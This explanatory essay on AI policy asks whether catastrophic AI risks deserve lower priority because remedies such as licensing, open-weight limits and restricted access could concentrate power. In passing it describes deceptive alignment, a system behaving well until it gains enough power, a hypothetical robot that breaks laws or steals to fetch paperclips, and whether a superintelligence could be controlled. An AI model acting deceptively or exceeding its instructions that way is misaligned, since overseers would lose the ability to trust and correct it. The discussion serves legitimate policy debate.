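# Ranking AI risks by the harms of their remedies, such as nonproliferation and licensing

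## What does it mean to rank a risk, and what are the remedies?

To rank AI risks by the harms of their remedies is to judge how much a danger matters partly by the harm that a proposed safeguard against it would do. This reasoning appears mostly in disputes over catastrophic risk from AI, meaning mass death, human extinction or a lasting loss of human control. Governments and researchers have proposed remedies for that risk, including licences for AI developers, limits on publishing AI models, and secrecy. Critics reply that such policies would concentrate power in a few companies and government agencies. Some critics also make the argument from the remedy's harms, which holds that the risk itself deserves less priority because the policies proposed against it would do harm.

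Suppose two people read a bill that would require companies to get a government licence before training an AI model above a certain size. Both expect the large companies to get licences and the small ones to give up, leaving three or four firms entrenched at the head of the industry, so both conclude that the bill is bad policy. One of them also concludes that the danger the bill targets, perhaps a pandemic that terrorists engineer with a model's help, matters less than the bill's sponsors think. Whether this further conclusion follows from the harms of licensing is an open question.

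The AI policy researcher Helen Toner takes a position close to the first reader's in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She accepts that AI could make massively harmful attacks much easier and that society cannot yet reliably prevent them, but she rejects a long-term clampdown on access to AI as ineffective and damaging to freedom. She also complains that many opponents of such a clampdown stop at rejecting it, which leaves the underlying problem unsolved. Some sceptics of AI catastrophe are closer to the second reader.

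### Size, priority and attention

When the second reader says that the danger "matters less", he could mean its size, its priority for action, or the attention it actually gets in public debate, deserved or not. The size of a risk is how likely the harm is and how bad it would be, regardless of the remedies. Its priority for action is how much of a limited budget, or of politicians' limited time, it should get, given the remedies available.

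These rankings can easily differ in medicine. Suppose one disease kills 10,000 people a year in some country, and the only drug against it damages the liver and adds a few weeks of life. A second disease kills 2,000 a year, and a cheap vaccine would prevent nearly all of those deaths. The first disease ranks higher by size, but the second should come first in next year's treatment budget, because money spent on the vaccine would save many more lives than money spent on the drug. Meanwhile, the newspapers write about neither disease because they are covering a tropical fever that has just killed eleven tourists.

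If doctors discover that the drug is even more toxic than they had believed, the first disease becomes an even lower priority in the treatment budget, though it still kills 10,000 people a year. It may well become a higher priority in the research budget, because a large harm with no decent remedy is a reason to look for one. So anyone who calls a risk a "priority" needs to say which kind of action and which budget they mean.

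The second reader therefore needs different evidence depending on what he means. If he means that the engineered pandemic is less likely or less deadly than people think, he has to talk about pathogens, attackers and what attackers can learn from models. If he means that governments should spend less effort on it, he has to talk about licensing too, and about whatever else might work in its place. If he only means that the subject takes up too many hearings, he can accept everything the bill's sponsors say about the danger. People often confuse these meanings. Calling a risk "overhyped" is a complaint about how much attention it gets, but listeners commonly hear it as a claim about how large the risk is.

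### Licensing

A remedy here is any policy meant to reduce a risk. Under licensing, a developer must have official permission before training or releasing certain AI models. Licensing therefore applies earlier than ordinary enforcement, in which a regulator can only fine offenders after the act. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early proposal for governing the most capable ("frontier") models, is modeled on other high-risk industries, where an operator must first get permission, then report regularly to the government and follow safety rules.

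Regulators can require a licence at different stages. A deployment licence lets a developer release a finished model widely, while a development licence is needed before training. *Frontier AI Regulation* gives two reasons for requiring a development licence: someone may steal or leak a model before its release, and a company may use a model only in-house, for example to develop intellectual property that it then sells. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) divides release in two, which gives three stages that could require permission: training the model, releasing its weights, and offering access through an API, which lets customers send requests to a model that stays on the developer's computers. As precedents, it cites American rules under which the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, the Food and Drug Administration controls stages of a drug's development, and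 the builder of a nuclear reactor needs one permit to construct it and another licence to run it. In each case, the company bears the burden of proving that its product is safe.

Most licensing proposals would require very few developers to apply. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would allow only developers who submit to oversight to train potentially risky frontier systems, because it estimates that only a handful of companies can carry out such training runs, and only once or twice a year. Those companies would notify the government before a run, describe their physical and computer security, report large data centres and large foreign cloud computing jobs, and hand over the results of safety tests. The US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley drew up a framework with similar requirements. According to *Certified Safe* (2024), a licence under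 their plan would depend on programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting, and regulators could audit applicants. All these schemes place the duty on the developer, so people who only use a licensed model need no licence.

Voluntary review is one of two arrangements that are easy to confuse with licensing. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, President Trump told agencies to design a framework under which developers could show the government certain models for up to 30 days before passing them to other trusted partners. The framework covers models whose skill at cyberattack and cyberdefence crosses a threshold that officials set by classified tests. A developer may decline to take part and still release its model. Under a clause of the order, nothing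 in this section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the scheme as "stopping short of formal licensing".

The other remedy close to licensing is a government power to halt deployment. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to have this power over catastrophically risky models. A company could then deploy a model unless the government stopped it, whereas under licensing it would need approval first.

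### Limits on open weights

A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone with suitable computers can download the model, run it in private and retrain it for a new purpose, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

A limit on open weights forbids developers from publishing a model's weights. It need not stop the public from using the model, because the developer can still sell access through an API, where it can refuse requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. The dispute over open weights is mostly about this difference in control. According to an account in Just Security, a journal of law and national security, supporters of openness say that it speeds up development and lets many outsiders look for flaws, while opponents fear that a private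 system's safeguards disappear once its weights are public.

Such limits vary in strictness. A government could ban open release altogether, ban it only for models above some level of capability, or require a licence for it, which would merge this remedy with the last one. It could also just delay release. Toner finds that many people who argue for keeping powerful models out of circulation, when pressed, want something like a wait of a year or two before anyone openly releases a new capability.

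### Secrecy and restricted access

Restricted access limits the use of a model to a chosen group. Companies can impose it without any law. In April 2026 the AI developer Anthropic announced that it did not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual skill at finding security holes in software, generally available. The programmer Simon Willison, who said he was left out, listed Amazon's cloud business AWS, Apple, Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation among those given access. They got it through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before attackers had comparable tools. Anthropic later added more partners. Its criterion, given in *Expanding Project Glasswing*, was that a successful attack on a partner's code could be catastrophic, and for most partners such an attack might affect more than 100 million people. A small firm whose software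 matters only to its own customers does not meet that criterion.

A government can also restrict access, and the restriction may affect people it was not aimed at. On 12 June 2026, US officials ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the country, from two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company could ensure compliance only by switching both models off for all customers, so Americans lost access too. The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide, while Mythos 5 returned to a set of US organisations,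 according to the update notes on Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page.

Secrecy goes further and withholds knowledge. At a minimum, a developer guards its weights against theft, which nearly everyone in the debate accepts. A stricter regime would restrict knowledge of training methods, test results or even a model's existence to cleared staff, much as governments classify parts of weapons physics. The rules can also be secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House finished its voluntary testing framework in August 2026 and had still not published it the following month. Outsiders could not check which models it covered.

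The categories overlap in practice. The June directive was legally an export control, but Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* treated it as the start of a licensing regime, because the government had shown that it could force any model it thought too dangerous off the market. By October, Conner (2026) was calling the administration's whole arrangement "de facto" licensing in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*. A developer who knows that officials can pull a model after its release has good reason to ask them beforehand, even if no statute requires it.

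### Nonproliferation and resilience

These remedies are collectively called nonproliferation, a term from nuclear arms control. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, defines nonproliferation as policy that seeks to limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI capabilities. Licensing limits who may build or distribute a model. Limits on open weights prevent a model from being freely copied, while restricted access and secrecy keep a finished model within a small group. Export controls on AI chips are also a form of nonproliferation, applied one step earlier in the supply chain.

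In a later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government serious about enforcing nonproliferation would need licences, limits on open weights and limits on API access together. Toner objects to permanent nonproliferation but favours limited efforts to delay the spread of a dangerous capability, provided that society uses the time to prepare.

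That preparation is resilience, the capacity of a society to withstand harm and recover from it, whatever its source. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that when the first internet worms did billions of dollars of damage, the response was to secure computers rather than ration them. Engineers hardened browsers and operating systems, companies paid outsiders to report flaws, and people got better at installing repairs. The equivalent for biological attacks is to screen orders for synthetic DNA, so that suppliers can catch requests for dangerous sequences whether the customer learned about them from a chatbot or a textbook. Toner adds stockpiles of protective equipment, surveillance for new outbreaks, and factories that can quickly scale up vaccine production.

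The burden of nonproliferation falls on AI developers, while resilience spreads it across hospitals, utilities, software maintainers, DNA suppliers and the legislatures that must fund them. A government can pursue both. Trump's June order gave officials a first look at powerful models, and it also set up a clearinghouse for finding and patching software flaws and told agencies to help rural hospitals and community banks obtain defensive tools. Project Glasswing restricts access in order to build resilience. But the two approaches sometimes conflict. Narayanan and Kapoor say that releasing models openly builds resilience because it promotes competition, but they concede that it could make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

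### The risks at stake

A catastrophic risk from AI is a risk of mass death, extinction or lasting loss of human control. It can come from misuse, when people use AI to cause destruction, or from misalignment, when a system acts against the intentions of its developer or user even though nobody wanted to cause harm. The term covers a wide range of harm, from extinction down to attacks that kill thousands, which Toner calls catastrophic.

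A systemic risk is a large harm that builds up across society, often without a single disastrous event. Narayanan and Kapoor's examples include worsening inequality, mass surveillance, the decline of the free press and democratic backsliding. These harms can occur even when individual AI systems work as their owners intend.

Concentration of power means that a few people or organizations hold economic, political or technical control, with few checks on how they use it. A company would have such power if every other business depended on its model, and so would an agency that secretly decided which models the public may use.

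Concentration of power is both a risk of AI and a possible side risk, meaning a new or increased risk that a remedy creates while reducing its target. Narayanan and Kapoor list it among the systemic risks, because AI could enrich and strengthen a few firms or rulers even without any safety policy. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns of it as a side risk, since export controls and gated releases could consolidate power in a few companies and US agencies. Someone who fears concentrated power most might therefore rank it first among the dangers of AI and, for the same reason, oppose a licence designed to stop a pandemic. But only the concentration that a licence adds counts against it. If three firms would have dominated the industry anyway, their dominance is a risk of AI rather than a side risk of licensing.

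## Who argues from the harms of the remedies, and what do they claim?

A small group of writers has developed the case against these remedies at length. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, have opposed licensing since 2023, as has Jeremy Howard of fast.ai, an organisation that researches and teaches AI. The philosopher Seth Lazar co-wrote an early article about extinction with Howard and Narayanan. They all expect the usual proposals to strengthen a few companies, but they draw different conclusions from this. Their shared claim can be a premise in at least four arguments, and a reader can accept one while rejecting the others.

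### Four arguments from one complaint

Take again the bill that would license the training of large AI models to help prevent an engineered pandemic. The simplest argument is the case against the remedy:

1. Licensing would entrench a few large companies.
2. This harm outweighs the protection that licensing would give against an engineered pandemic.
3. Therefore governments should reject licensing.

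The conclusion is about the bill. Someone who accepts it can still put the pandemic at the top of the list and look for another defence. The argument from the remedy's harms starts from the same premise and goes further:

1. Licensing would entrench a few large companies.
2. A risk deserves less priority if the policies proposed against it would do harm.
3. Therefore the engineered pandemic deserves less priority.

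The second premise is the disputed one. Few people would accept it as it stands, because a bad bill is no reason to neglect a danger that better masks or vaccines could reduce. Its defenders would at least have to add that no better policy exists.

The attention argument is about what politicians and the public spend their time on:

1. When politicians concentrate on catastrophe from AI, they neglect other harms, such as surveillance, or make them worse.
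2. Those other harms are more likely or more urgent.
3. Therefore catastrophe should get less attention.

The argument that concern about extinction distracts from other AI risks could be sound even if no legislature passed a licensing law, as long as hearings about extinction kept displacing hearings about surveillance. It would fail if worry about one danger of AI made politicians more willing to act on the others.

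The argument from interest is about the people who raise the alarm:

1. Many people who warn of catastrophe run companies that would gain from licensing.
2. People who would gain from a policy are unreliable judges of the need for it.
3. Therefore the public should discount their warnings.

A company's interest in licensing is a good reason to ask for independent evidence of the danger it warns about, but it doesn't settle how much to discount the warning. The danger may be real anyway, and people with nothing to gain from licensing also warn of it.

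### Extinction as a global priority

In May 2023 leaders of AI companies and other technologists signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, replied that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important. They granted that recent advances had perhaps made it more likely that a future system would go rogue and wipe out humanity, but pointed out that a pandemic was still under way and that the war in Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat. They argued that the company leaders who signed should have shut down their data centres at once if they thought AI was about to kill everyone. But if runaway AI still depended on a scientific advance that nobody could foresee, they wanted governments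 to deal first with the harms AI was already causing and the inequality it was sure to worsen.

The three authors also argued that focusing on rogue AI "might exacerbate the more likely risks", because the greatest dangers of past technologies came from people who used them to accumulate power and wealth. The company leaders who signed the statement were in the best position to do this, and they had proposed regulations that would "further cement their power". The argument is also about the leaders' interests, since the authors were wary of people who profit from introducing a dangerous technology and also ask the public to trust them to control the danger.

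So the article bases its conclusion about priority partly on the harm of the proposed regulations. None of the other 2023 texts comes as close to arguing from the remedy's harms. Still, the article relies mostly on its claims about urgency. It could omit the sentences about cementing power and still conclude that extinction is not a global priority. If the claims about urgency were removed instead, what remained would be a complaint about who was raising the alarm and which rules those people wanted, plus an assertion, backed by little evidence, that attention to one risk was making others worse.

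The claim about urgency is also the one that has become dated. In May 2026 the journalist Thompson (2026) reported in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 percent chance that AI would reach the point of improving itself by 2028. The argument from interest applies to Clark too, so a reader may discount his forecast. But anyone who ranks a risk low because it is far away has to revisit the ranking as time passes.

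Lazar and colleagues also compared a rogue AI with a "rogue human" who uses AI, such as a terrorist who engineers a pandemic with a chatbot's help. The rogue human could do the same damage much earlier. This comparison shifts priority away from misaligned AI, but not away from catastrophic risk.

### A cure worse than the disease

By early July 2023 Kapoor and Narayanan had argued against licensing in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, on the newsletter they now call AI as Normal Technology. Their first objection was that licensing would be hard to enforce. A malicious developer can ignore a licensing law, so the government would have to monitor data centres for large training runs, but equally capable models keep getting cheaper to train. Between 2012 and 2019 the cost of training an image-recognition model to the same performance fell by a factor of 44.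 They estimated that anyone could train a model like Falcon, then among the most capable open language models, for less than $1 million. Licensing would therefore delay malicious developers by a few years at most.

In the meantime only a handful of companies could build leading models, and Kapoor and Narayanan listed five risks that this concentration would worsen. A security flaw in one model would expose thousands of apps. Employers who screened applicants with the same model might all reject the same person. A few developers would set the bounds of acceptable speech, and they could also sway opinions on a huge scale. The companies would gain more influence over their regulators.

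These objections are compatible if law-abiding developers would follow licensing rules while criminals and hostile states ignored them. Licensing could then limit lawful development to a handful of companies even if a capable model costs less than $1 million, and it would burden the wrong people. That is a good case against licensing, but it doesn't show that the risks are small. Kapoor and Narayanan wanted academics, companies and NGOs to build and evaluate leading models because they thought this was a better way to uncover and address the risks. Their argument about the industry's self-interest is also about licensing. They saw the lobbying for it as regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own benefit.

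In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) considered how the licensing proposed in *Frontier AI Regulation* would turn out in two possible futures. If AI never becomes powerful enough to destroy society, licensing would be unnecessary and might let companies capture a fairly valuable market, which would be a shame but one "we can live with". If AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, licensing could be disastrous. Howard argued that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will do no harm, so the public would get only a narrow service, such as a chat window, while a few insiders kept the full model. Everyone who cared about power or money would then try to steal the full model, bribe someone for it, or spend about $100 million to train their own. Howard feared that this gap in power would lead to violence and the subjection of whole societies.

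In Howard's argument, licensing does more harm the more powerful AI is, and he told readers to focus on the case where AI turns out to be "a very big deal indeed". He therefore cannot use the argument to show that the danger is small, because licensing is only as harmful as he claims if AI is extremely powerful.

Howard's essay does contain an argument about attention. He warned against letting science-fiction scenarios distract people from immediate harms, and he quoted Aidan Gomez, a co-inventor of the neural network design behind today's leading language models, who called endless debate about an AI takeover "an absurd use of our time". Howard also cited a forecast of a less than 1 percent chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043. These passages fit badly with the rest of the essay, because a reader who believed that forecast would mostly expect the future in which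 licensing does little harm.

### What *AI as Normal Technology* ranks, and why

Narayanan and Kapoor published their own ranking in April 2025, in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compared AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades while people remained in control. If AI is normal in this sense, they wrote, systemic risks such as inequality and surveillance become "far more important than the catastrophic ones", such as a loss of human control. They did not claim that this ranking holds in every possible future, and they presented normal technology as the median outcome, without giving a probability.

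They reasoned that systemic risks come from people and organisations that use AI to advance their own interests. This doesn't distinguish systemic risks from terrorism, since a terrorist who uses a chatbot is also advancing his own interests. Later in the essay, they list terrorism and cyberwarfare alongside inequality among the dangers that concern them more than superintelligence. The risk they do rank low is catastrophic misalignment. They call it by far the most speculative risk they discuss, meaning that further research could show the true risk to be zero.

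Their argument for this depends on how organisations adopt machines. Suppose someone tells a robot to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible, and the robot ignores traffic laws or steals. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it. Organisations let a system make important decisions only after it has behaved well in less important ones, so a machine that took commands too literally would fail long before it could endanger humanity.

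Organisations may not be so careful. *AI is not normal technology*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that the US armed forces already use AI widely, and that competing companies have reason to tolerate errors. The paperclip example also leaves out a system that behaves well only until it has enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor treat this possibility, called deceptive alignment, as an engineering problem that AI can help to solve.

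This whole dispute is about the size of the risk, not the harms of a remedy. The harms of nonproliferation come up later, in the essay's section on policy, and the ranking would be the same without that section.

Narayanan and Kapoor also take catastrophe seriously in their objections in the policy part. They argue that nonproliferation would leave society relying on one barrier, so a leaked model or a failed alignment technique would come as a bigger shock.

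They say the risk from biological weapons is real but is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, because the defences, such as restricting dangerous materials and equipment, are the same either way. They warn against relabelling old dangers as AI risks and then favouring remedies aimed at AI. They still take bioterrorism seriously. They repeat the complaint that governments spend far too little on pandemic prevention, and they would be glad if fear of AI got governments to spend more.

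### Does anyone take the disputed step?

A slide in Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay, comes closest to this argument in their work. It is headed "Worry about unchecked capitalism, not superintelligence", and the only text below the heading is the claim that many proposed defences against superintelligence require a concentration of corporate and government power and would decrease resilience. Someone who saw only this slide could reasonably conclude that the harm of the defences was the reason to worry less. But slides leave out connecting words, and on the next one Narayanan recommends protecting the free press and labour markets as "the best defense against catastrophic risks".

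In a later guide to the essay, on their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that their views on safety rest mainly on the belief that people can control AI systems without first aligning them, and that doing so does not look particularly hard. If they are wrong, the ranking loses its main support, however harmful licensing may be.

Their critics have mostly read them this way. *AI is not normal technology* takes them to mean that catastrophe is improbable, and replies that priority depends on probability multiplied by impact, so an improbable disaster can still come first. It also accepts that their conclusions about resilience may be right even if AI is not normal technology. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts rapid progress, says the biggest disagreement is over whether AI will begin to improve itself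 within 2 to 10 years. Both replies are right to challenge the forecast, because the ranking comes from it.

Sceptics of regulation outside the group can also keep the two questions apart. Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026) discusses a post by Dean Ball, a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation. Ball sees a strong case against broad regulation of AI in advance, but he also thinks that highly capable systems may pose cyber and biosecurity risks that are hard to dismiss. Gomez did want less talk of extinction, but he called the scenarios fantastical and a distraction, which is a claim about the size of the risk and the attention it gets. Readers are more likely to take away the argument from the remedy's harms as an impression than to find any of these writers defending it as a conclusion.

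### Defences that undermine each other

Narayanan and Kapoor bring in the costs of remedies to solve a different problem. They think that policymakers face a dilemma, because a defence that helps in one future could do damage in the other:

| Policy | If AI is normal technology | If AI becomes a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Nonproliferation | Increases market concentration and weakens resilience | Might help to contain it |
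| Competition and open models | Build resilience | Might make it harder to control |

Defending against a superintelligence would require humanity to unite against it and put AI under central control. That conflicts with defending against people who misuse AI, which would require spreading power widely and making capable models available to hospitals, software maintainers and anyone else who might be attacked.

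Narayanan and Kapoor think compromise is unlikely to work, though legislators would naturally seek it, and the table suggests why. A law that licensed the largest models and left the rest open, for example, would still entrench the companies that own the largest models, and an uncontrollable system might still emerge from an open one. Narayanan and Kapoor also do not expect evidence to bring the two camps together soon, and they do not trust probability estimates for weighing one future against the other.

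Some policies, such as transparency rules, early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, avoid the dilemma because they would help in either future. Competition and open models would not help in both, yet Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to pursue them "cautiously" and be ready to change course. This advice relies on their own forecast. They reject nonproliferation even though they admit that it might be necessary against a superintelligence. They first decide which future is likelier and then choose the remedy to suit it, whereas the argument from the remedy's harms starts with the remedy and reasons back to the risk.

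In reply to the dilemma, a commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten suggests that mishandling a world of normal AI is probably better than mishandling one on its way to superintelligence. If so, governments should accept some concentration of power to guard against the worse outcome. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that this might not protect anyone, because they think nonproliferation could also make catastrophes worse. The commenter's argument therefore succeeds only if restrictions would contain a superintelligence, and Narayanan and Kapoor say only that they "might".

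Another option is to postpone the choice. *Radical Optionality* argues that governments should build the institutions they would need to govern transformative AI while its capabilities and risks are still deeply uncertain. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably support much of this, since they also want more technical expertise in government. They would worry more about an agency that used its new capacity to restrict models before anyone had shown that restrictions were needed.

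### Thompson's case for extraordinary regulation

That worry dominates their exchange with Derek Thompson. Thompson praised *AI as Normal Technology* and agreed that growth and employment figures so far fit a normal technology, but he was less reassured about the dangers. He argued that normal technologies go through a period of chaos before regulators catch up, as American meatpacking and coal mining did. Cars changed the world but did not turn themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses, he wrote, whereas AI systems could rapidly develop capabilities that strain the economy, the law and government if they start to build better AI systems.

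According to Kapoor and Narayanan's reply for the Knight Institute, Thompson also stressed that AI acquires abilities even its developers did not expect, and he feared that it would quickly become dangerous in many fields beyond hacking and biology. From this he concluded that AI is abnormal, and he had written that treating it that way "compels the government to create extraordinary regulations" that keep companies from selling products that are too dangerous. He did not specify these regulations, which matters because unpredictable danger is a reason to prepare but does not show that a government should ban sales rather than, say, pay for better security in hospitals.

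The reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, appeared the same month, May 2026. In it Kapoor and Narayanan tried to define extraordinary intervention precisely. An intervention is more extraordinary if it restricts people before there is evidence of harm, if it burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and if it bypasses the normal process of government. A ban on open weights to prevent some future terrorist attack would meet the first two conditions, and all three if a president imposed it by emergency order. They argued that more extraordinary interventions need stronger justification.

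Kapoor and Narayanan expected the harms of AI nonproliferation to grow over time. Nuclear nonproliferation has taken decades of diplomacy, an international inspection agency and even military confrontation, although a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, and they estimated that publicly available models lagged the most capable ones by a few months at most. A government that insisted on nonproliferation would need ever stricter controls, and might end up deciding which AI research people may publish. Kapoor and Narayanan asked supporters of extraordinary measures to say where they would stop.

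This is a slippery slope argument, and the history they cite gives it mixed support. In two of their examples, the government retreated. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill that originally would have criminalised sharing any bomb-making instructions online, but Congress passed a much narrower version. The government also restricted the export of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some, but courts and the executive branch later rolled the restrictions back. Their example of dynamite does support the argument, because terrorists used it widely after its invention and it spurred an expansion of FBI surveillance.

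Kapoor and Narayanan's reply is the clearest example of opposing the remedy without ranking the risk lower. They agreed that AI poses misuse risks and wrote that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies would be "at real risk" from AI-assisted cyberattacks. They also accepted some restrictions, saying that voluntary evaluation before release could give defenders time to prepare and calling export controls on chips a modest intervention. But they argued that if such measures gain only a few months, governments urgently need to use that time to strengthen their defences.

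## How could licensing AI models concentrate power?

Licensing could strengthen the companies that hold licences, the officials who grant them, or both. How much it strengthened them would depend on details such as which developers had to apply and who wrote the tests. The proposal that Howard attacked in 2023 left many of those details open.

### The best-known proposal

*Frontier AI Regulation*, published in July 2023, had 24 authors, some from universities and think tanks and others from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They wanted governments to help develop safety standards, collect information from developers of frontier models, and make sure they met the standards. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities, let outside experts examine them, decide how to release them based on the risk, and keep checking them after release. For example, a chatbot that knew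 only school biology would need no extra restrictions, but an assistant that could design a pathogen capable of causing a COVID-level pandemic and autonomously order its manufacture should not be released.

Licensing was the strictest of several ways to enforce these standards. The paper recommended it only for the highest-risk AI, where other methods looked inadequate, and warned that licensing 2023's systems could burden developers more than the danger justified.

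The paper also lists ways its own proposals could backfire. Licensing could centralise power in the companies with licences, so the paper calls for governments to be able to stop abuses of market dominance and support wide access to low-risk systems. It also suggests subsidies to help small developers comply. It warns that corrupt or authoritarian governments could abuse the power to block models, and that regulators who rely on companies for expertise could end up favouring them.

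Howard gave feedback on the paper, but in his essay he accused it of failing to address a "huge, gaping problem", the difference in power between people with the full model and everyone else. Readers have disagreed about whether this was fair. The paper does discuss centralisation, abuse by governments and capture, which someone who had read only Howard's essay would not expect. He also wrote that its kind of compliance would require bombing data centres and monitoring every computer in the world. But the paper assumes that frontier models will stay expensive to train, and it says that if millions of people could afford to build them, governments might do better to regulate how people use models and to defend against dangerous uses. This is close to Howard's own proposal to regulate risky applications such as medicine, protect sensitive places such as chemical laboratories, and make people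 disclose when they connect AI to them.

Howard considered centralisation the main danger, but the paper gives it only one short paragraph near the end and does not estimate how large the effect would be. A competition authority might be able to do little about a company whose private model is far more capable than anything the authority can use. The paper therefore acknowledges the problem but does not solve it.

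### Has any country adopted licensing?

In May 2023, two months before the paper appeared, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, told a US Senate hearing that a new agency should license AI systems above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke those licences. Two years later he told senators that requiring companies to get government approval before a release would be disastrous for American leadership in AI.

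OpenAI's position in 2026 is somewhere between these. In June it limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. Altman said that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he disliked "the government picking the customers", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) quotes an unnamed developer in the same situation, which accepted such a launch as a "short-term step" while it worked with officials on a repeatable process for later models.

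No country appears to require a licence for every advanced model before its release. China comes closest. Since August 2023, a company that offers the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion has had to carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. In practice registration works much like permission, but models that a company uses only internally are exempt. The EU's AI Act does not require developers to get permission before release, but developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess their risks and notify the European Commission, which can require them to withdraw a model.

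For 18 days, the US export-control order described earlier, issued in June, required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to two models, Mythos and Fable. Congress had still not passed a federal AI law by mid-October, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The main bills would create a power to stop dangerous models but would not require every developer to get permission. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, the FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives would let the government halt deployment. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators want a similar power. Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill.

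Nobody can yet measure how a general licensing law affects the AI industry, but we can follow a license application through such a law and ask who would gain power at each stage.

### From threshold to withdrawal

Officials first have to decide which models need a licence. A published threshold for computing power is easy to check, but it misses dangerous models trained efficiently enough to fall below it. A threshold based on what a model can do tracks the danger more closely, but it gives more discretion to whoever designs the tests.

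Trump's voluntary scheme of June 2026 shows how much discretion the government can have. The National Security Agency administers the scheme's classified benchmarks, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). This secrecy may let the government change the scope of its review without telling or consulting the public, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). If a mandatory licence worked this way, the start-up might not know whether its next model needed one, while the large company would be more likely to know because its staff talk to officials every week.

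Much of the cost of applying for a license is fixed. If security, testing and paperwork cost $20 million per model, a company that spends $1 billion on training pays an extra 2 percent, while a start-up that spends $40 million pays an extra 50 percent. The start-up's investors may decide that it should build products on the large company's model instead.

A law can avoid much of this by exempting small companies. Illinois SB 315 covers only developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and a licensing law could use the same cut-off. The start-up would then pay nothing until it had become a large business, when $20 million would be at most 4 percent of its revenue. This is a good answer to the claim that the compliance costs of licensing must drive small firms out of business. But a laboratory that has raised $3 billion from investors and sold almost nothing would also be exempt, however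 dangerous its model was. The subsidies in *Frontier AI Regulation* would avoid that safety gap, since a small developer would get help with the costs but still have to pass the tests.

Incumbents have the most influence over the tests. Regulators need people who understand frontier models, and many of those people work for the companies that the rules cover. A large company can send staff to every meeting about standards, where they may in good faith recommend the tests that their employer already runs. A start-up would then have to rebuild its procedures to match its rival's. This would be a mild form of regulatory capture.

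Altman's request for licensing in 2023 looked to many critics like a more deliberate kind of capture. His later opposition makes the simplest version of that story harder to believe, because a company that expected licensing to keep out its competitors would have a reason to keep asking for it. OpenAI's interests may have changed, or it may now prefer no strict rules at all. Industry influence can weaken rules as easily as it can turn them into barriers. Trump was due to sign a broader version of his order on 21 May but delayed it, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*. If large companies do control the regulator, they may therefore get a licence too weak to burden anyone, which would neither concentrate the industry nor prevent a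 pandemic.

Once the tests are done, an official decides whether to grant the licence, and delay alone can do serious damage. If public models are as close behind the best ones as Kapoor and Narayanan think, the start-up could lose its whole lead during a six-month review, while the large company could rely on income from its other products. A deadline would help, but if licences were granted automatically after 60 days, an overworked agency would end up approving models that nobody had checked.

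Howard feared that an undemocratic licensing board would become "potentially the most powerful group in the world", because it would decide who could build the most powerful technology. Even if AI is that powerful, the board's power would depend on whether courts and legislators could overrule it.

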